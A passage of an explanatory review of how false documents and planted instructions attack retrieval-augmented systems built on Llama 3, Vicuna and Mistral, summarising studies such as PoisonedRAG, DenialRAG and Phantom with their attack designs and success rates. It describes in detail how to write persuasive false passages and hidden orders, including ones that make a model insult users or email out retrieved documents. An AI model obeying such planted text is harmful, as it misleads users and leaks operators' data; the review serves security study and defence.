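# Security of Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral in retrieval-augmented systems

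## What are these models, and what does a retrieval system add?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developers set by training it on a very large body of writing. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. Llama 3 (from Meta), Vicuna (from the university group LMSYS) and Mistral (from the French company Mistral AI) are three well-known families of these open-weight models. A family includes all the versions and sizes released under one name, along with the variants that other people have fine-tuned from them.

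On its own, a model can draw only on what it learned in training, its parametric knowledge, which will not include a hospital's treatment protocols or last week's price list. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds software that looks up relevant passages in a document collection and gives them to the model along with the question. Organisations can then update the documents without retraining the model, and if the model is open-weight, they can keep both documents and questions on their own systems. But anyone who can write to the document collection can also put text into the model's input, and this causes most of the security problems.

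### From a question to an answer

A visitor to a town library's website might ask its chat assistant, "When does the library close on Saturdays?" The model will not have learned the answer in training, so the system has to find it.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the library's documents (opening hours, membership rules, event notices) into short passages, which together form the corpus, *K*. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and a database stores the result. When the question *q* arrives, the retriever *R* embeds it in the same way, scores every passage by its closeness to the question and returns the *k* best, the "top-k". With *k* set to 3, these might be the opening-hours page, a notice about holiday closures and a paragraph on Saturday story time. The software pastes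 them into a prompt template, a fixed text with blanks, which typically holds an instruction to answer from the passages below, then the passages, then the question. The generator *G*, the language model itself, replies that the library closes at 5 pm.

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, a study of poisoning attacks, write the whole procedure as

*a* = *G*(*q*, *R*ₖ(*q*, *K*))

In the formula, *R*ₖ(*q*, *K*) is the set of *k* passages that the retriever picks for question *q*, and the generator *G* produces the answer *a* from the question and those passages. The generator also receives the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the formula omits. The corpus *K* appears only inside *R*ₖ, so a document can affect an answer only if the retriever selects it. If Mistral replaces Llama 3 as *G* while the question, retriever and corpus stay the same, any systematic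 change in the answers comes from the generator.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides these systems into six stages: external sources, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly, generation and delivery of the response. An attacker can interfere at several of these stages, but the choice of model family mainly affects generation.

### One stream of text

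The pasting step deserves a closer look. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, describe it as building an augmented query, *q′* = (*q*, *D*), where *D* is the set of passages the retriever returned. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given everything that came before:

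*p*(*y* | *x*) = ∏ₜ *G*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍before t₎)

Here *y* is the answer, *y*ₜ is its token at position *t*, and *x* is the entire input. The formula has no separate term for the operator's instructions and nothing to mark who wrote each token. If someone phrases a sentence in the holiday notice as an order, the model receives it in the same form as the library's own instruction to be brief and polite.

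Developers train chat models with special marker tokens that separate the system prompt, the user's turn and the model's replies. A model can learn to give more weight to text after one marker than after another, but this is a learned statistical tendency and can fail. Simple RAG templates also tend to put the retrieved passages inside the user's turn, beside the question. A well-built database application sends commands and data through separate channels, so a customer's surname that looks like a command does no damage, but these language models have no such separation.

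Developers also cannot simply train the model to distrust its passages, because the system is designed to make the model defer to them. Zhurekbay and colleagues point out that models trained to follow instructions often go along with a passage that contradicts what they learned in training, provided the passage is coherent and reads as authoritative. This helps the library's system give the right Saturday hours after they change, but it also helps an attacker who can insert a passage make the system give false ones.

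### Three families from 2023 and 2024

LMSYS, a group of students and faculty from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, San Diego and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, announced Vicuna, the earliest of the three models, on 30 March 2023. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the group fine-tuned Meta's original LLaMA model, meaning that they continued its training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, in this case about 70,000 conversations that people had held with OpenAI's ChatGPT and posted on a website called ShareGPT. Training took one day on eight GPUs, and the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. In August 2023 the group released version 1.5, which starts from Llama 2 instead. Vicuna's architecture and most of its knowledge therefore come from Meta's models, while its conversational manner comes largely from ChatGPT. Llama 3 also descends from the earlier Llama models, but it came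 later from a new training run and shares no weights with Vicuna.

Vicuna had almost no deliberate refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. LMSYS filtered some inappropriate conversations out of the training data and warned that it had not sufficiently optimised the model for safety. Vicuna presumably learned any refusals it does produce from ChatGPT's replies in the shared transcripts. LMSYS screened users' messages in the public demo with OpenAI's moderation service, but that filter was separate from the model, so people who download the weights do not get it.

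Mistral AI followed in autumn 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) present a base version and an Instruct version, which they fine-tuned on public instruction datasets and describe as a "simple and preliminary demonstration" of how easily the base model adapts. They offer an optional four-sentence system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful content. With this prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test, and its score on MT-Bench, a measure of conversational quality, fell from 6.84 to 6.58. To show that the model did not refuse too much, they asked it how to kill a Linux process, a routine computing task. Mistral gave the command, while Llama 2 with Meta's own safety prompt declined.

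A perfect score on 175 requests is weak evidence, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the model refuses without the prompt. The guardrail is also text, so in a RAG system it has to compete with the retrieved passages in the same input. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) notes that the documentation contains little information about Mistral's safety training. Mistral AI later added larger models under the Mixtral name.

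Meta released Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in April 2024, and the 3.1 versions, including one with 405 billion, in July. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes pre-training on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. Meta then trained the models further with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

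Meta used both methods to train the model to refuse harmful requests. It collected adversarial prompts and taught the model safe responses to them, then added "borderline" prompts, which look harmful but are not, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. It tracked both how often the model broke the safety policy and how often it refused a harmless request. The 8-billion-parameter model, which operators with modest budgets can run, needed a larger proportion of safety examples than the 70-billion one to reach comparable safety. Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that checks inputs and outputs for hazardous content, but it protects only the operators who install it. By Meta's measurements, the 405-billion model broke policy significantly less often than a competing open model but refused more harmless requests. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because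 the benchmarks are internal and the competitors are anonymous.

Llama 3 has heavy refusal training, Mistral's is light and poorly documented, and Vicuna has almost none. This is not a general ranking of their security, because refusal training concerns harmful requests, and a question about Saturday hours is harmless whatever the retrieved passages contain.

### Open weights, and who still uses these ones

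The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks for an account of a model's training data as well as its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included such an account, although a Swiss public consortium has published a model's weights, data and training code together. The Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral families all fall short of the definition in different ways. Mistral 7B has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but its developers published no pre-training data. Meta wrote its own community licence for Llama 3. LMSYS restricted Vicuna to non-commercial use and had no plans to release the conversations it was trained on. An operator can therefore inspect and alter every parameter of these models but cannot look up what data they were trained on.

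Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral are old by the standards of the field. Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched the level that the best publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B was in a similar position at its release, 71 days behind the best closed model.

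*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and counted 476 million downloads of Llama models between November 2023 and March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family, which overtook Llama in September 2025, had 942 million. Mistral's early models dominated the open ecosystem for a time, but all European models together, including Mistral's, had only 163 million. Hugging Face's own figures for 2026, up to mid-August, show 227 million downloads for Meta, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*, and 2.045 billion for Qwen, according to *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026) in the Russian technology outlet iXBT. Researchers have also moved toward Qwen. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among 2026 papers that used a single model family,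 22.0% chose Qwen, 8.6% Llama and 0.8% Mistral.

These counts are rough. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) put downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at more than 500 million in 2025 alone, which is more than the ATOM total for the whole family over 28 months. Part of the gap probably exists because Lambert and Brand removed unexplained spikes from their earlier data. Downloads also don't track the number of users well. An automated test pipeline may download the same model every night, while a company that serves thousands of customers from one copy adds only one download. Meta does much worse when measured by traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models. Its share of open-model use there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, although that series covers only the ten most-used open models each month.

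Small size is a large part of why people still run these older models. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the class of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, account for a third of the downloads in the ATOM data. Jaiswal and colleagues describe small models as the usual choice of universities and small companies that have a local GPU, a limited budget or strict privacy requirements. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also lists auditability and data privacy among the reasons for adoption. The analyst firm theCUBE Research observes that downloads gather around smaller, older and more stable models that organisations have already built into production pipelines, while new releases get the attention. Replacing the generator in such a pipeline means retesting everything around it. Developers also still build on Llama, whose share of new fine-tuned variants on Hugging Face held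 at about 10% through a year with few releases from Meta.

### What the attacker can do

Suppose someone wants the library's assistant to give the wrong closing time. Zhurekbay and colleagues define a deliberately weak attacker for such a case. The attacker knows the question, the right answer and the wrong answer they want, and can add exactly one document of at most 100 words to the corpus. They cannot see the retriever, the generator, the system prompt or the other documents, and cannot send the system a test question. The document could be a Wikipedia edit, a web page written to rank well in search, or a contribution to a shared internal wiki. Adding passages to the document store to change a system's answers is called corpus poisoning. The operator controls the rest of the system but not everything other people write in the sources it draws on, and does not know which passage is hostile.

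Other researchers assume the attacker may have more access. Arzanipour and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who can only send questions and read the replies, from white-box attackers, who can see a component's parameters. They assume white-box access comes from being an insider or from a leak. That fits a closed model better than an open one, because an outsider without access to the library's server can still download the same generator if they know or guess which one it runs.

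The attacks have five goals. The right-hand column of the table classifies them by the classical security properties that Xu and colleagues use.

| Goal | At the library | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer | The assistant gives 9 pm as the closing time | Integrity |
| Obedience to a planted instruction | A notice contains an order, and the assistant carries it out | Integrity |
| Leaked documents | The assistant recites staff notes from the corpus | Confidentiality |
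| Harmful output | The assistant writes material that refusal training should have blocked | Integrity |
| No answer | The assistant declines to give the Saturday hours | Availability |

The second goal is called indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows an instruction in a document as if the operator or user had given it. Researchers call the last goal jamming when a planted document causes the refusal. Leaks don't always require the attacker to add a document, because a visitor can sometimes extract the corpus just by asking the right questions. With harmful output, the user may be the attacker or an ordinary person whose question happened to retrieve a bad passage.

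In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers study poisoning, which means tampering with documents before they are retrieved. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers study defences applied at that stage.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test queries on which the attacker gets the intended result. If an attacker poisons 100 questions and gets the chosen wrong answer on 60, the ASR is 60%. The rate depends heavily on how a study defines success. Zhurekbay and colleagues count a success whenever the reply contains the attacker's answer as an exact string. If that answer is "9 pm", they count a reply that mentions a notice giving 9 pm and then corrects it to 5 pm, but not a reply that says "nine in the evening".

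The rate also mixes two components. Leaving aside the cases where the model would have produced the wrong answer unprompted,

ASR = P(the retriever selects the poisoned passage) × P(the generator gives the attacker's answer, once it has the passage)

Suppose the retriever returns the poisoned passage for 80 of 100 questions, and the generator follows it on 60 of those 80. The overall attack success rate (ASR) is 60%, but the generator followed the poisoned passage 75% of the time when it was retrieved. Only the 75% figure describes the generator, which is Llama 3, Vicuna or Mistral. A low ASR may mean that the generator resists false passages or that the retriever seldom returns them.

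## How easily do false documents change each model's answer?

Most experiments on this question build on the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025). The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer to it, for instance that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI, and then adds texts to the corpus. Each text must meet two conditions: the retriever returns it when someone asks the question (the retrieval condition), and the model gives the wrong answer when it reads the text (the generation condition). These conditions match the two probabilities whose product is the ASR.

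Each PoisonedRAG text has two parts, one for each condition. It opens by repeating the question, because no other text resembles the question more closely, and continues with a short false paragraph written by GPT-4. Zou and colleagues also tested the parts separately on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, using Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. The retriever always returned texts that contained only the question, but the ASR was 3%. When they inserted only the false paragraphs, the retriever missed about half of them and the ASR was 69%. With both parts, the ASR was 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, the false paragraphs worked just as well without the question.

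The main experiment used five inserted texts per question in corpora of 2.7 million passages (Natural Questions), 5.2 million (HotpotQA) and 8.8 million (MS-MARCO, a set of Bing searches and web documents). With 100 target questions from each set, the attack success rate (ASR) was 88–99% across all eight generators. It was 91–98% for Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), 88–97% for three sizes of Vicuna, and 89–99% for the closed models PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

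These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because the generators are several years old and the test favored the attacker. The retriever returned five passages, the attacker had inserted five, and on HotpotQA the attacker's texts took all five places. The model therefore saw no true passage and could only have answered correctly from its parametric knowledge. A rate above 90% there is weak evidence of how a model responds when it sees both false and true documents. This test also provides most of the evidence on Vicuna, because the newer comparisons that include Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model leave Vicuna out.

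### One false passage

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that few real attackers could insert enough false texts to outnumber the true ones. In a check of 50 queries from Natural Questions, the retriever usually returned fewer than three relevant passages out of five, so five false texts would outnumber them. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, inserts a single text that presents the correct answer as outdated and the wrong one as the latest information. It succeeded 84–98% of the time on four GPT models, compared with 52–83% for PoisonedRAG with only one text. They did not test CorruptRAG on any open-weight generator.

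Zhurekbay and colleagues did so in the DenialRAG experiments. They kept the attacker to a single short passage and compared five ways of writing it:

- Bare assertion states the wrong answer as a plain fact. This is PoisonedRAG with one text instead of five.
- Invented citations attribute the wrong answer to experts or institutions, as in an earlier attack called AuthChain.
- A claimed update treats the true answer as old news. This is CorruptRAG, in a version that a language model has rewritten as ordinary prose.
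- Direct injection orders the model to give the wrong answer.
- Explicit denial, the method that Zhurekbay and colleagues propose, names the true answer, rejects it and gives a reason.

The example question for explicit denial is how many episodes are in season 4 of *Chicago Fire*. The correct answer is 23, but the attacker wants the model to answer 24. The false passage gives 24, along with the season's air dates, and attributes the figure of 23 to earlier summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode. It cites network and production records as support. A reader without an episode list at hand would probably believe it.

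Zhurekbay and colleagues present DenialRAG's mention of the true answer as a departure from earlier attacks, which they say avoid it so as not to remind the model of what it knows. But CorruptRAG's text also mentions the true answer, in order to call it outdated, so the two attacks are more alike than this suggests. DenialRAG adds an explanation of how the supposed mistake came about.

### Mistral 7B against Llama 3.1 8B

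Zhurekbay and colleagues took 100 questions from each of the same three datasets and kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The retriever supplied five passages per question. They tested eight generators without any defence, including the Instruct versions of Mistral 7B (v0.3) and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Type of passage | Mistral, Natural Questions | Llama, Natural Questions | Mistral, HotpotQA | Llama, HotpotQA | Mistral, MS-MARCO | Llama, MS-MARCO |
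|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 68 | 56 | 73 | 55 | 61 | 47 |
| Invented citations | 87 | 83 | 86 | 78 | 81 | 75 |
| Claimed update | 77 | 66 | 85 | 74 | 70 | 75 |
| Direct injection | 50 | 84 | 57 | 92 | 41 | 85 |
| Explicit denial | 89 | 88 | 94 | 89 | 86 | 80 |

Mistral and Llama are vulnerable to different attacks, although their averages across all fifteen figures are nearly the same, at 74% and 75%. Bare assertions changed Mistral's answers more often than Llama's, by 12 to 18 points. Direct injection worked on Llama 84–92% of the time and on Mistral 41–57% of the time. Explicit denial changed at least 80% of both models' answers. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so gaps of four or five points may be noise, but the injection gap is at least 34 points.

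The choice of attack can change which model looks safer. An operator who tested Llama and Mistral only with PoisonedRAG would pick Llama, and one who tested them only with injection would pick Mistral. But a single well-written denial misleads either model more than four times out of five.

Zhurekbay and colleagues also broke the denial passage into parts to find out which ones mattered. The figures below are percentages averaged over the three datasets.

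| Version of the passage | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 90 | 86 |
| Denial cut to one sentence | 87 | 83 |
| Denial that does not name the true answer | 80 | 77 |
| Denial moved to the last sentence | 81 | 71 |
| Key terms from the question left out | 74 | 73 |
| No denial, only the wrong answer | 70 | 67 |

Removing the denial lowered the attack's success by 18 or 19 points on both models, and a one-sentence denial kept most of the effect. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that naming the true answer helps because it ties the rejection to the answer the model would otherwise give. Leaving out the question's key terms weakened the attack almost as much as removing the denial, and more on HotpotQA. The main reason is probably retrieval rather than persuasion, since a passage that shares fewer words with the question is less likely to reach the model.

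Two further tests on Natural Questions bypassed retrieval by always putting the false passage in the prompt, so they come closest to measuring the generator alone. With the false passage as the only context, the ASR was 87% on Mistral and 86% on Llama. Adding 19 genuine passages changed it to 93% on Mistral and 83% on Llama. The false passage's position among five passages made almost no difference, with the ASR between 93% and 95% on Mistral and between 89% and 93% on Llama. The generation probability for this kind of passage is therefore around 0.9 for both models.

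Two other groups also found small gaps between model families when the text was a false account rather than an order. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) expanded the claimed update into a longer story with invented events and several supposed authorities. They tested it on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and two small Qwen models, again with one document per question. The ASR was 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO, so the four models differed by at most six points on any dataset. However, the corpora were tiny, with at most 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA, so the retriever had little else to return. The ASR would probably be lower with a corpus of realistic size.

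*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B, using full-size corpora and 1,000 questions per dataset. The attack inserts ten documents per question. Each document mixes the false claim with harmless material and does not repeat the question, which makes it harder to filter out. Averaged over seven defences, the ASR was 60.8% on Llama and 62.6% on Mixtral for HotpotQA, 31.6% and 32.4% for Natural Questions, and 24.7% and 25.9% for MS-MARCO. The two models differ by less than two points on each dataset. Because the figures are averages over defences, they are not comparable with DenialRAG's.

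Jung and colleagues also tested direct injection and again found the gap between Llama and Mistral's models. Under one of the seven defences, which only re-sorts the passages by relevance, injection succeeded on Llama for 70% of Natural Questions queries and on Mixtral for 36%. The figures were 64% and 43% on MS-MARCO, and 70% and 62% on HotpotQA.

### Closed models are not safer as a group

The DenialRAG results give little support for switching to a paid closed model because of the Mistral and Llama figures. In the table, the middle column averages all fifteen combinations of attack and dataset, and the last column gives the attack with the highest average over the three datasets.

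| Generator | Weights | Average ASR, five attacks | Most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Open | 74% | Explicit denial, 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 75% | Direct injection, 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | Open | 46% | Explicit denial, 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 75% | Direct injection, 87% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 46% | Explicit denial, 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 69% | Direct injection, 88% |
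| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 73% | Direct injection, 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 50% | Claimed update, 79% |

GPT-5.2 was about as easy to mislead as Mistral 7B, and direct injection succeeded against it 99% of the time on HotpotQA. DeepSeek-V4-flash, which Zhurekbay and colleagues ran on their own hardware, tied with GPT-4o as the most resistant of the eight models. Newer models from the same company were not reliably more resistant. Explicit denial succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-4o, 69% on GPT-5.2 and 40% on GPT-5.5.

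Zhurekbay and colleagues put Mistral, Llama, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini in a "cost-tier" group and the rest in a "frontier" group. Every attack did worse on the frontier group, but the drop varied widely. Explicit denial fell by 30 points, from 83.5% to 53.2%, while the claimed update fell by only 12, from 76.5% to 64.7%. They argue that a strong model can check a denied fact against what it learned in training, but that this helps little when the passage concedes that the old answer used to be right. For example, a model that has learned that a season had 23 episodes has grounds to reject a claim of 24, but no such grounds to reject a notice that a library's closing time has changed from 5 pm to 9 pm.

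The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Thornton's *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which reports attack success rates of 93.3% on Llama 4, 60% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53.3% on both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 46.7% on GPT-5.3. Thornton concludes that open-weight models can be dramatically more susceptible. His experiment differs from the others in several ways. He used only 15 scenarios per model, so each scenario is worth 6.7 points and the gap between Claude and GPT-5.3 is two scenarios. He put two planted documents and five harmless ones in the prompt. He counted an attack as successful when the answer contained usable attack instructions, such as how to get around a company's login checks, so the experiment tests harmful output more than false facts.

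The attack succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios on Llama 4 and 7 on GPT-5.3, a difference large enough to take seriously despite the small sample. But Llama 4 is a different generation from Llama 3, and it was the only open-weight model in the experiment, so the result can't show that open-weight models in general are more vulnerable. DeepSeek's result in the DenialRAG experiments suggests otherwise.

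Claude may be an exception among the closed models. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran poisoning attacks against ten generators, including Llama 4, in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which has the same lead author as CorruptRAG. All ten were vulnerable, but Claude resisted markedly better than the rest, especially when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer. Jung and colleagues found a similar tendency on HotpotQA with two smaller closed models. Averaged over their defences, direct injection succeeded 18% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 33% on GPT-5.4-mini. Claude's advantage was much smaller against the camouflaged documents, which succeeded 55% of the time on Claude and 62% on GPT-5.4-mini, almost the same as on Llama 3.1 8B.

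### How much depends on the retriever and the corpus

Jung and colleagues also tested different retrievers with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. On HotpotQA, the ASR of the camouflaged documents was 61% with Contriever (the retriever most of these researchers use), 51% with a small Qwen embedding model and 41% with an older OpenAI one. Replacing Llama with Mixtral on the same questions changed the result by two points. For that attack, changing the retriever would help an operator far more than changing the model family.

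The contents of the corpus matter even more. In the benchmark study, Zhang and colleagues enlarged five question-answering datasets with passages that contain the correct answer, then repeated the attacks with GPT-4o-mini as the generator. Most queries on the original Natural Questions retrieve only one passage with the right answer, while queries on the enlarged versions retrieve several.

| Attack on Natural Questions | Original corpus | Medium enlargement | Large enlargement |
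|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG | 88% | 50% | 20% |

Part of this drop happens at retrieval, because the added passages push the false ones out of the top five. The false texts filled nearly all of those places in the original corpus but few in the largest one. The wording of the false text also mattered. On the medium corpus the retriever returned the two attacks' texts about equally often, yet CorruptRAG succeeded more than four times as often as PoisonedRAG. CorruptRAG describes the other passages as out of date, which gives the model a reason to ignore them, while PoisonedRAG only asserts the false answer and leaves the model to choose between competing statements. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues added correct passages as a defence in the original CorruptRAG paper, the ASR fell from 69% to 14% for PoisonedRAG but only from 95% to 81% for CorruptRAG.

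This probably also explains why 19 extra genuine passages did not weaken the denial attack on Mistral and barely weakened it on Llama. The passages came from the ordinary Natural Questions corpus, and few of them would have stated the answer. Extra context helps when it repeats the true answer, and being genuine is not enough. The facts most at risk are therefore those a corpus states only once, as most facts are in many organisations. The library, for example, has one page with its Saturday hours, so a single false page would match it in number.

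The corpus also affects how easy an attack is to notice. Thornton wanted his planted documents to appear for one chosen question and stay out of the results for harmless ones. On a collection of 67,941 posts from a computer-security forum, the retriever returned both planted documents for the chosen question in 38% of 50 attempts. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, it returned them every time, but also for more than 90% of harmless questions, because nothing else in the sample resembled them. An operator would have a good chance of noticing that. In a small test on 156,777 documents from a security vendor, documents Thornton had written for other collections never appeared in the results, while documents adapted to the vendor's collection appeared in all three scenarios.

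False documents can be less effective in a chat with several turns, because software often rewrites the user's latest message using the earlier ones before it searches. Most attackers in these experiments copy the exact question into the false document. Zhang and colleagues found in their benchmark that rewriting weakened these attacks because the new question no longer matched the copied one.

The models may look more resistant on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO than they would be in practice, because these datasets ask about public facts that a model may have learned in training. Jung and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with and without retrieved documents. It answered 49% of HotpotQA questions correctly with documents and 37% without them. On NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events, it answered 29% correctly with documents and 3% without them. Questions about a hospital's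 internal protocols or a library's opening hours are much more like those in NeoQA, since the model has learned nothing in training that would contradict a false passage.

The one available comparison did not find a higher attack success rate on such material. Jung and colleagues tested their camouflaged documents on both datasets, with Llama as the generator and a defence that removes suspicious passages. The attack success rate was 23% on NeoQA and 29% on HotpotQA. However, the defence also removed more than half of the retrieved passages on NeoQA, both false and genuine, so the comparison doesn't show how Llama would behave on private documents without a filter.

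## Which models obey instructions hidden in retrieved documents?

Someone who wants to interfere with the library's assistant could plant a false notice that the library closes at 9 pm on Saturdays, or one that orders the assistant to recommend a particular bookshop in every reply. If the model accepts the false closing time, it gets a fact wrong while doing its job of answering from the passages. The attacker achieves an indirect prompt injection if the model obeys the order to recommend the bookshop.

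An order can do things that a false fact cannot, such as change the tone of every answer, make the model recite other passages, or make it send an email if the operator has connected it to an email account. The model's training also helps less against an order, because nothing it learned shows whether an order in a notice really came from the operator. However, an order is harder to get retrieved. The retriever tends to find a false passage about Saturday hours because it resembles a question about Saturday hours, whereas an order to recommend a bookshop doesn't resemble anything visitors ask.

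In the DenialRAG experiments, direct injection worked much better on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B. But the injected instructions only asked for a wrong answer, which a false passage could also have produced. Other researchers have planted instructions with wider effects.

### An order that waits for one word

In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) wanted one planted document to affect every question that mentions a chosen word, such as a brand or a celebrity's name, and no other questions. Users type this word, called the trigger, in their ordinary questions. The attacker in PoisonedRAG had to prepare texts for each target question, but a single Phantom document about Xbox would cover any question that mentions Xbox.

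The attacker's document begins with a string of tokens tuned against the retriever, so that the document scores high on questions with the trigger and low on the rest. It ends with a command in plain English. Against some models, the attacker also inserts a second string, tuned to make the generator more likely to carry out the command. Producing this second string requires white-box access to a generator, which the command alone does not. Success with the command alone therefore better shows how readily a model obeys ordinary words in a document.

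The main experiments used the MS-MARCO collection, with Contriever returning five passages per question. The four generators were Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B (version 1.5) and two sizes of Google's Gemma. Chaudhari and colleagues used 25 real queries for each trigger and repeated every experiment three times. One command was to write negatively about the trigger and begin the reply by saying "I hate" it. The table gives the percentage of queries on which the command worked, and the last column gives the percentage for which the retriever returned the planted document.

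| Trigger | Llama 3 8B, command alone | Vicuna 7B, command alone | Vicuna 7B, with the tuned string | Document retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 88 | 57 | 89 | 91 |
| LeBron James | 96 | 17 | 81 | 96 |
| Xbox | 85 | 68 | 88 | 89 |

Dividing the ASR by the last column gives the generator's share of it. Llama 3 obeyed the plain command 96–100% of the time when the document reached it, and Vicuna 18–76% of the time. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma obeyed it on 80–91% of all queries, nearly as often as Llama 3. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma obeyed it on only 40–51%, but the attacker's tuned string raised this to 83–84%.

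Chaudhari and colleagues say the tuned string breaks the model's alignment, the training meant to keep its behaviour acceptable, but this doesn't fit Vicuna well because it had almost no refusal training. More likely, Vicuna 7B is less reliable at following instructions and often went on answering the user's question. The rate at which it obeyed hidden instructions also ranged from 17% to 68% depending on the trigger, so a test using only the trigger "LeBron James" would have made it look much safer.

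However, Llama typically obeyed only at the start of its reply, writing that it hated Xbox and then answering the question properly, sometimes with an apology for the opening. Vicuna and the smaller Gemma more often went on to insult the product or person. Chaudhari and colleagues count all of these replies as biased opinions, but the insults would hurt a company more, and a user would find Llama's typical reply merely strange.

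Chaudhari and colleagues ordered Vicuna to insult people who asked about BMW and Llama 3 to threaten them with death. The command alone succeeded 0% of the time with either model. After much longer tuning, the success rates rose to 52% for the insults and 28% for the threats. These rates can't be used to rank the models because each received a different command.

The most worrying result for Llama involves an email function, which Chaudhari and colleagues described in the system prompt as an operator would for an assistant that can send messages. The planted document, with Marilyn Monroe as its trigger, told the model to email the retrieved text to an outside address, though no user had asked for an email. Llama 3 8B called the function correctly in 54.7% of cases with the command alone and in 64.0% with the tuned string. The retriever returned the document every time, so all the failures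 came from the generator. These rates measure correct function calls, not how often a complete copy of the passages would have arrived. Chaudhari and colleagues report this test only for Llama 3, not for Vicuna or Mistral.

### Mistral in a shipped product

*Phantom* tests Mistral only through ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that runs a RAG system over a user's own files on a recent NVIDIA graphics card. Chaudhari and colleagues kept the default settings, which on their machine were a compressed version of Mistral 7B as the generator and four retrieved passages per question. NVIDIA does not disclose the retriever, so the researchers tuned the planted document against Contriever and relied on it to work on ChatRTX's retriever too. The commands in the document were plain text, with no tuning against Mistral.

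In one test, they kept the program's small default collection of gaming articles and added a single malicious file with "Xbox" as the trigger. The file ranked first in the search results, and Mistral began its answers with a statement that it hated Xbox. In the other test, they loaded about 50,000 publicly released emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and chose "credit" as the trigger. Mistral output the emails the retriever had found. A finance question without the trigger produced a normal answer.

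The evidence consists of screenshots of a few conversations, with no success rate. It shows that the attack can work on Mistral in a product people can download, but it gives no basis for comparing Mistral with Llama 3 or Vicuna. Chaudhari and colleagues were also somewhat fortunate with the retriever, since in a separate test a document they had tuned for Contriever never reached the top five results with two other retrievers. They reported the attack to NVIDIA.

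### Getting the order in front of the model

In most tests of indirect prompt injection, the researcher puts the planted text straight into the prompt or into a collection with little else in it. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security, 2026), object that this skips the hardest step, retrieval. They planted one document per target question in 11 standard search collections, ranging from 26,000 scientific abstracts to the 8.8 million passages of MS-MARCO. Each document contained an instruction to answer "Yes" to any question and ignore every other passage.

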